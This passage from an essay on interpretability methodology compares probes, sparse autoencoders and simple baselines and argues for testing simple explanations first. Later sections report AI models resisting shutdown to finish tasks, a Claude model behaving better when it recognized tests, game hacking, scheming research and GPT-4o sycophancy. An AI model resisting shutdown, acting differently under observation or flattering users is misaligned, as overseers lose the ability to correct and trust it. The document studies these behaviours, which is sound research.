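Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

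*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word must always have the same label in them, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task is therefore a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion.

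*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorize a lot produces a long message, even if it ends up accurate.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position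 alone could not explain their success.

### Maps of space and time

A well-known claim based on probes is that language models contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 models names including those of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and used linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and year of death. With the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for the coordinates and 0.84 for the year. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. They concluded that the models have more than superficial statistics and contain the "basic ingredients of a world model".

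Gurnee and Tegmark also identified a simpler explanation, in which the model has a separate feature for each country and no other geographical knowledge. A latitude probe could give the France feature a weight of 46 and the Japan feature a weight of 36. It would then place every French town at 46° north, using a map it had learned from its training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. With the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes got directions between regions roughly right but not the absolute positions. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence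 that the model represents more than country membership.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a simple baseline on their data, which they had not done. He used pretrained word vectors like those of Shen and colleagues, which reflect the words that tend to appear near each word. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of linear probe on the result. He also tried entity vectors, which work the same way but have one vector for each Wikipedia article, so different places called Paris have different vectors. The table covers the names that have entity vectors.

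| Input to the probe | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half the variance without any network processing the name. Places in the same region share vocabulary, and spelling also carries some information. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

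Measured by R², entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Barenholtz acknowledges that the vectors had two advantages. Someone had already identified which place or person each name meant, and the vectors came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place names. The vectors are also less precise than Pythia, with twice the median error, a difference that R² does not reflect.

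R² is a lenient test of a map. Always guessing the average location of a place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.36 for Llama-2-7B, 0.25 for entity vectors and 0.07 for averaged word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average location.

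However, one of his results supports Gurnee and Tegmark. He removed everything from Llama's activations that a linear model could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, higher than the original probe's. So the activations contain information about where a place is within its country, although the original probe made little use of it. When he also removed what word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so these word vectors account for only some of that information.

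Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding cannot distinguish an internal map from associations between words. He does not conclude that language models lack such maps, and he leaves aside evidence from interventions and from single neurons. The distinction between maps and associations may be less sharp than it sounds, since word vectors that place most cities in roughly the right part of the world could count as a crude map.

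Averaged word vectors also do well on tests used to support claims about models' inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported in 2026 that, in 25 language models, a direction in the activations separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and counting keywords reached 0.73. Word vectors also identified emotions in stories written by another language model that was instructed never to name the emotion, with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 across 12 emotions. A story about desperation could still mention unpaid bills and lost jobs, which tend to appear near the word "desperate."

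Some studies don't compare their method with a simple baseline. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) put presidential speeches in order by projecting their embeddings onto a line from early speeches to late ones. For news articles, they included a control that draws the line between randomly chosen dates. This control can rule out noise, but not the possibility that the result simply reflects changes in news vocabulary over the years.

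### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe looks for a concept that the researcher has already named. An SAE instead learns from activations without labels and proposes its own concepts. For a list of activations x, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most of the numbers in z to 0. Each number in z is called a latent and has its own direction in W_dec, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active (nonzero). Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping the number of active latents small. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 latents for 2,304 activations, with perhaps 160 latents active at a time.

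Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could describe the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training for sparsity favors the second description because it uses only one latent. That description is correct if the network stores a concept along (0.6, 0.8). But if the network stores two concepts, one along each axis, that often occur together in these proportions, the sparser description wrongly merges them into one.

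Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to do so.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

If an SAE's latents are real concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe. An SAE can't add information, but like the decryption in Xu and colleagues' comparison, it might make the information easier to use, particularly when training data are poor.

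In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression to up to 128 of them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

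Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods who picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data and uses it on the test set. They calculated the practitioner's average test AUC with and without SAE probes in the quiver. If they had compared the best SAE probe with the best competitor on the test set, the side with more versions to choose from would have had an advantage.

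With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the average because a method sometimes does well on validation data by luck, and the practitioner then picks it over a better one.

They then tried four harder conditions:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- unbalanced classes, with the positive class making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of examples
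- wrong labels, for up to half of the training examples
- test data that differed from the training data, for example by being in another language

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes to the practitioner's set of methods gave no average gain, although the practitioner picked them on up to 40 tasks. Validation data would be misleading in the other two conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on the activations. Logistic regression did at least as well as the SAE probe on average with wrong labels, and better on changed test data. The researchers repeated the core experiments on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

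The labels of the latents help explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent labelled as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on changed test data by 0.024. SAE probes have the advantage that researchers can see and remove an irrelevant input, but this did not make them the better choice overall.

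### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detection, which means recognizing whether a text contains a concept, and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it includes a concept in its answers. The tests used two Gemma models and samples of 500 concepts, taken from existing lists of SAE latents and their labels.

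The most important simple baseline was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. To detect the concept, researchers measure how far a text's activations point in the resulting direction. To steer the model, they add a multiple of that direction to its activations. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

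| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method introduced with AxBench | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

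Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) perform worse than difference-in-means at both detection and steering, and prompting is far better than either at steering. But using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained a suitable latent, and most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from misleading labels on the latents.

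A logistic regression on word counts scored 0.914 on the detection test without using Gemma at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the machine-written test data. Methods that read Gemma's activations could improve on that score by at most a few points, so a high detection score is weak evidence of what Gemma represents.

The linear probe is one of the best methods for detecting concepts, but it steers the model less well than an SAE. A direction that detects a concept well in activations may therefore not steer the model well. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected a concept didn't improve steering either.

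Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents by matching them to users' tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, kept those with a measurable effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but remained behind prompting.

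This shows that AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen latent can do. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because the procedure kept at most the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. It therefore tested concepts that the SAE already handled well, while LoRA's reference score came from AxBench's own list of concepts. The procedure also uses labelled data, and not needing labels is one of the main attractions of SAEs. Comparing SAEs with prompting is fair when the goal is only to make the model talk about a topic such as baseball, though Jørgensen and Hansen reasonably suggest that prompting can seem an unfair competitor when the model has been trained to follow instructions.

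### SAEs with random parts

An SAE that loses to a simple baseline may still have meaningful latents. A more direct test is to compare it with a null baseline, such as an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find apparently interpretable features even in random transformers. This can happen because a random network still gives different words different activations, and a latent that responds only to "Paris" is easy to interpret. Interpretable latents are therefore not evidence of anything the network learned.

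A baseline can also randomize part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn from it. One version fixed the SAE's directions at random values and trained only the rest. Another let the directions move but kept them close to their random starting points. A third kept the encoder's weights random, so chance largely decided which texts activated each latent.

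They report that these restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a latent, given a description of that latent. Probing uses the single most relevant latent to classify texts. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model output that Paris is in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French.

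These figures come from different restricted versions, none of which matches the trained SAE on everything. The table covers one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

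The probing result is a serious problem for using this test to validate an SAE. Guessing scores 0.5, so the fixed directions achieve 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. The fixed directions did contain some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to have the same overall pattern of variation as real activations. Completely random directions scored slightly lower, at 0.669.

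The editing result is less convincing. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. SAEs with fixed directions improve on 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does. Only the version with movable directions matches the trained SAE, and the limit that keeps those directions "close" to their starting points is loose. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs could therefore learn a great deal about where the real features lie.

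The scores fit this explanation. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 when the minimum similarity was 0.9, to 0.681 when it was 0.95, and to about 0.56 when the directions could not move at all.

The restricted SAEs also don't fully match the trained ones. In 30 comparisons with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Their lead in probing also tended to grow when the probe could use five latents. For the SAE in the table, the five-latent probing score was 0.849, against 0.797 for the best restricted version. Training improves an SAE, but SAEs that have learned much less can still score highly on these tests.

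### A test with known features

With real networks, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a similarity of at least 0.8 with that of any latent.

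| SAE design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The designs that failed still explained about 70% of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction. In the more realistic test, where some features were much rarer than others, every design recovered mainly the most common features.

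TopK's success shows the problem is solvable in principle. TopK fixes the number of active latents for every input, which Korznikov and colleagues suggest leaves less room for alternative descriptions. But on real activations, restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained one, so its advantage may not extend to them.

The artificial data are simpler than a real network because the features occur independently. But packing 32 features into each dimension makes them hard to recover, and nobody knows whether real networks do this. The test does show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while finding almost none of the right features.

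### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis wrongly identified parts of its brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the number of locations tested. A scan measures thousands of locations, and if each has a 5% chance of a false positive, some will appear to respond by chance.

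*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, since probes, SAEs and even methods based on interventions can return plausible explanations of random networks. It separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the choice of examples or the random start of training, or on a missing correction for multiple tests.
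- Misspecification: no explanation of the allowed type fits the network well, for instance because the method considers only linear features.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as reporting that a network computes a concept because a probe can read it.

The paper proposes a test that deals mainly with the first and last of these. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. Next, the researcher randomizes the network's weights B times and applies the same method to each random network. The p-value is

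p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is 1/101 with 100 random networks and 1/21 with 20, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 5% level.

Some apparent findings about BERT failed this test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of random networks, though later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and survives random processing.

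The claim about maps held up better. On Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, the embeddings of Pythia-160m, a very small model, gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers ended with a clearly higher R² than the random ones. Training therefore added to the geographical information that a linear probe could read. This agrees with Barenholtz's finding that much of the signal is available from the words alone and that larger networks add to it.

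*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test "a low bar", because passing doesn't solve non-identifiability. It illustrates this with a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. Someone who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the output, and someone who switches off A finds the same for B. Both explanations are accurate and equally simple, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 distinguishes them, because the output changes to 1, which the B-only explanation does not predict. It is easy to see which intervention to try in this tiny network, but usually not in a large one.

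The paper describes other limits of its framework. A researcher could still choose the question and the allowed explanations so that a favourite explanation comes out best, though readers could see those choices. The framework is not meant for exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, or for studies of whether explanations help people.

### SAEs as tools for discovery

The strongest case for SAEs is in exploratory work. Difference-in-means, probes and prompting all require someone to name the concept first, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for, and its losses to other methods on a list of 500 named concepts don't count against that use.

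Simple alternatives to SAEs exist for some kinds of discovery, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, but they could get similar results without SAEs. They also cite a few successes, each concerning a single case. In one, switching off SAE latents was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

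Null baselines matter even more for discovery, because there are no labels to check a surprising concept against. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs also produced latents with convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". On the artificial data, the SAEs mostly missed rare features, which is a further problem for discovery because a concept nobody has thought of is more likely to be rare than common.

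An SAE can still suggest a true hypothesis. Duede's defence of the aftershock network applies here too, provided the evidence for the hypothesis comes from somewhere else. A researcher who finds a latent that seems to track deception, for example, could collect new labelled examples, check that word counts and a random network perform worse, and then test whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs, and propose that new designs should have to beat the restricted versions by a substantial margin.

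## Whether interpretability work should test simple explanations first

Barenholtz tried averaged word vectors on the place-name data three years after Gurnee and Tegmark had published their claim about maps. Mignan and Broccardo fitted their two-parameter model a year after the aftershock network appeared. Both tests were cheap, and the original researchers could have run them before publishing. The case for making this the normal order of work has three premises:

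1. If a simple account predicts the evidence as well as an elaborate one does, the evidence gives no reason to favour the elaborate account.
2. Testing the simple account usually costs much less than developing the elaborate one.
3. Researchers easily persuade themselves that a rich story is true.

The first premise follows from the rule for updating the odds between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | elaborate account) / P(evidence | simple account)

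If both accounts give the evidence the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, so the evidence supports neither the elaborate account nor the simple one.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose an elaborate analysis takes 60 days and a simple test takes two. If the simple account explains everything of interest, the researcher can skip the analysis. Testing first therefore saves time on average if the chance of this is above 2/60, or about 3%. The premise fails when the simple test takes too long, for example when it requires training a second large language model.

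Some of the evidence for the third premise comes from researchers' descriptions of their own work. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that the team that ran the 113-task comparison was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The team had wanted SAEs to win, but the improvements disappeared each time it looked hard for a strong baseline. The premise supports running the simple test early, because someone who has spent months on an elaborate explanation has an incentive not to look for a rival explanation.

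### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar rule, now called Morgan's canon, since Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it. Morgan's dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, though an observer might have thought it understood latches.

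*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes what happened when researchers neglected simpler explanations. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught apes to sign and reported that the apes had learned elements of language. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange. Nim might simply have been producing signs until food arrived, and earlier researchers had not ruled out this explanation.

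Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers don't want). One study of chess-playing models counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although a model might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control for experiments in which a model wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts too, its wavering over shutdown is not by itself evidence that it wants to survive.

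The canon has many critics. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, separates four versions of it:

- The prohibitive version bans explanations of animal behaviour in terms of mental states.
- The conservative version tells researchers to accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data.
- The restraining version tells them not to accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available, but lets them remain undecided.
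- The cautionary version only reminds students of past mistakes, such as the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer.

One objection is that "simpler" has no single meaning. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, crediting both with the same sophisticated ability requires one evolutionary change in a common ancestor, while giving each species its own mechanism requires two. Someone who counts evolutionary changes will prefer the shared ability, but someone who ranks mental abilities will prefer whichever explanation requires less sophisticated ones. Interpretability has the same difficulty. The gzip classifier is simple in that it fits no parameters, but not in the sense of being a weighted sum.

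Another objection is that researchers can credit animals with too little. Psychologists once assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Fitzpatrick illustrates the possible harm of a bias toward lower explanations with Karl von Frisch's discovery that honeybees tell each other where food is. Von Frisch needed decades to establish this, and throughout that time he could have settled for the simpler explanation that bees followed the scent of returning foragers. A researcher who accepted that explanation by default might have stopped investigating.

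Researchers can also accept simple explanations of neural networks too readily. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns against this error and its opposite. It also says that image classifiers rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, but Burgert and colleagues' experiments with smoothed images are evidence against the texture explanation.

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule called Evidentialism, under which researchers should endorse an explanation, simple or complex, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. This agrees with the first premise, that evidence which supports two explanations equally favours neither.

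In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend Morgan's reasoning, though not necessarily the canon itself. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty accounts for everything an animal does, there is little reason to think the higher one evolved. The argument applies poorly to neural networks because they can contain several pathways that can each produce the same output.

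A narrower version of the canon applies better to language models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests ruling out a simple process first when there is independent evidence that the species has it. Associative learning, for example, occurs in nearly all vertebrates. The equivalent in a language model is information about which words are in the input, which researchers can recover even from networks with random weights. A researcher who finds a "concept" in a language model should therefore rule out word identity first, whether or not simple explanations are more likely in general.

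### Method minimalism

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, is the strongest current statement of the case for trying simple methods first. The interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now picks a problem that matters for AI safety and a "proxy task", a measurable test of progress on that problem. Under its rule of "method minimalism", the team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and uses or invents complex ones only when these fail.

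The team's main reason is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or how lower error related to an SAE's usefulness. The team concluded that in the first six months it had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable description of any activation.

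In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the prediction that a probe built on a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The SAE probes did worse, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still considers SAEs powerful for exploratory work.

Anthropic found that a simple method worked on a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The Google DeepMind team notes that researchers must check another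 possible explanation in such cases, that the direction itself contains something related to misbehaviour, though it doubts that this happened here.

Method minimalism is a rule about methods, while the three premises are about explanations. A simple method can lead to a complex explanation, as when someone reads a model's written reasoning and concludes that the model is plotting. An elaborate method can also reveal a simple mechanism. Method minimalism and the rule of testing simple explanations first lead to the same choice when a simple method can test a simple explanation directly.

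### A case of apparent self-preservation

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems, in some cases after being instructed to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models had acquired a drive to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation, that the models had received two conflicting instructions without being told which took priority.

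The researchers first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. Whenever the model had been told in advance to allow shutdown but did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The researchers then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
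| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit answers early, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. They also clarified how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently believing that this would allow the shutdown.

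Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero failures in 500 runs with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

The experiment is a good test because the two explanations predict different results. If Gemini had a strong survival drive, it should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and resisted somewhat even after finishing the task. If conflicting instructions caused the resistance, it should have occurred only while the conflict was unresolved, which is what happened. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the result does not rule out a weak preference for survival. Gemini also often suggested in its reasoning that the shutdown might be part of a puzzle, so it may not have treated the threat as real.

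Clear instructions did not always prevent models from resisting shutdown. Palisade's own clarified prompts only reduced resistance, and they were less effective than the new ones when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the more effective wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, confirms that the wording matters. It also reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

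In the discussion below the post, one commenter argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a capable model may learn to do it without valuing survival for its own sake. On this view, the clearer instruction outweighed that reasoning but didn't show that it was absent. In reply, a member of the team distinguished a model that resists because shutdown would stop its current task from one that tries to preserve itself in general. The results completely fit the explanation based on the current task, so the team no longer counted the behaviour as evidence of general self-preservation.

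Both sides accept that the models resisted in order to finish their task, but they disagree about how dangerous that is. The commenter expects more capable models to use the same strategy for many goals, whereas the team thinks a goal developers can override in plain language is much easier to manage. A further experiment could give a model its goal through training instead of a prompt, then test whether a clear instruction still overrides it.

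### When a sufficient explanation is not the actual one

An explanation can fit all the evidence and still be wrong about what happened inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies two sources of this problem. In underspecification, the data fit many explanations, and researchers can narrow them down by restricting the kinds they allow. In overdetermination, as in the paper's A OR B network, several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour. Preferring simple explanations would pick out only one of them, so researchers need more targeted interventions.

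Even interventions can give misleading results. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The temporary effect came partly from disruption to other regions. Deep networks can also compensate when a researcher switches off one component, so a small effect doesn't show that the network wasn't using that component.

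A simple explanation may be sufficient without being correct. This is a good reason not to accept it on sufficiency alone, but a much weaker reason not to test it early, since the elaborate explanation may have the same flaw. A researcher who tests the simple explanation first learns which observations fit both explanations, and therefore where to look for evidence that distinguishes them.

### Task scores, understanding and basic science

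In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh objects to judging interpretability by task scores, because a method can help people understand a model without helping them control it, or the reverse. Methods that examine a network's internals require more resources than prompting, so if task scores decide which projects continue, only those that improved a score will, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works.

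One of yogesh's examples is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that the translation may describe structure that isn't in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text. Such a tool might help with monitoring but explain little.

The Google DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. A task can also be to make a prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The shutdown study used this kind of task, and its result both explained the behaviour and provided a way to control it.

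That reply works when the task is a prediction on which rival explanations differ. It works less well for contests like AxBench's steering test, where prompting can outperform other methods without revealing anything about a model's internals. The objection also applies to the team's view that people should judge even full reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply published four days later, defends full understanding as a goal and reports progress toward simpler circuits that still describe the network faithfully.

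In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, Richard Ngo worried about how its approach would affect basic science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that a demand for results within ten years might have steered them elsewhere. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and wants part of the field to pursue it. But it expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. It advises them to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that can confirm the findings.

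Some successful projects needed more than two weeks. The post describes one at Anthropic in which researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The team's work on Claude's ability to recognize tests also began with curiosity about what would happen if they steered the model.

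Ngo's objection is about which questions people work on and how soon they expect a benefit. Someone can spend ten years on a question with no known use and still compare each result with one from a random network. Early testing would discourage basic science only if researchers treated a tie with the simple baseline as a reason to give up.

Another objection is that interpretability has already proved useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several improvements that came from studying networks. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by tracing an existing classifier's decisions in a new way. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", components that help a Transformer continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model.

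These examples are good evidence against dismissing the field. They don't show that researchers should skip simple tests, because Potts doesn't compare each analysis with a simpler one. Potts also concedes that interpretability had produced no clear success in AI safety yet. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its internals. The later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to a safety success. It required access to the model's internals, but only a very simple method for using them.

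### Three rules of different strength

"Simple explanations first" could mean any of three rules, which need different premises.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Report the simple account's results alongside the elaborate one's | A tie does not favour the elaborate account |
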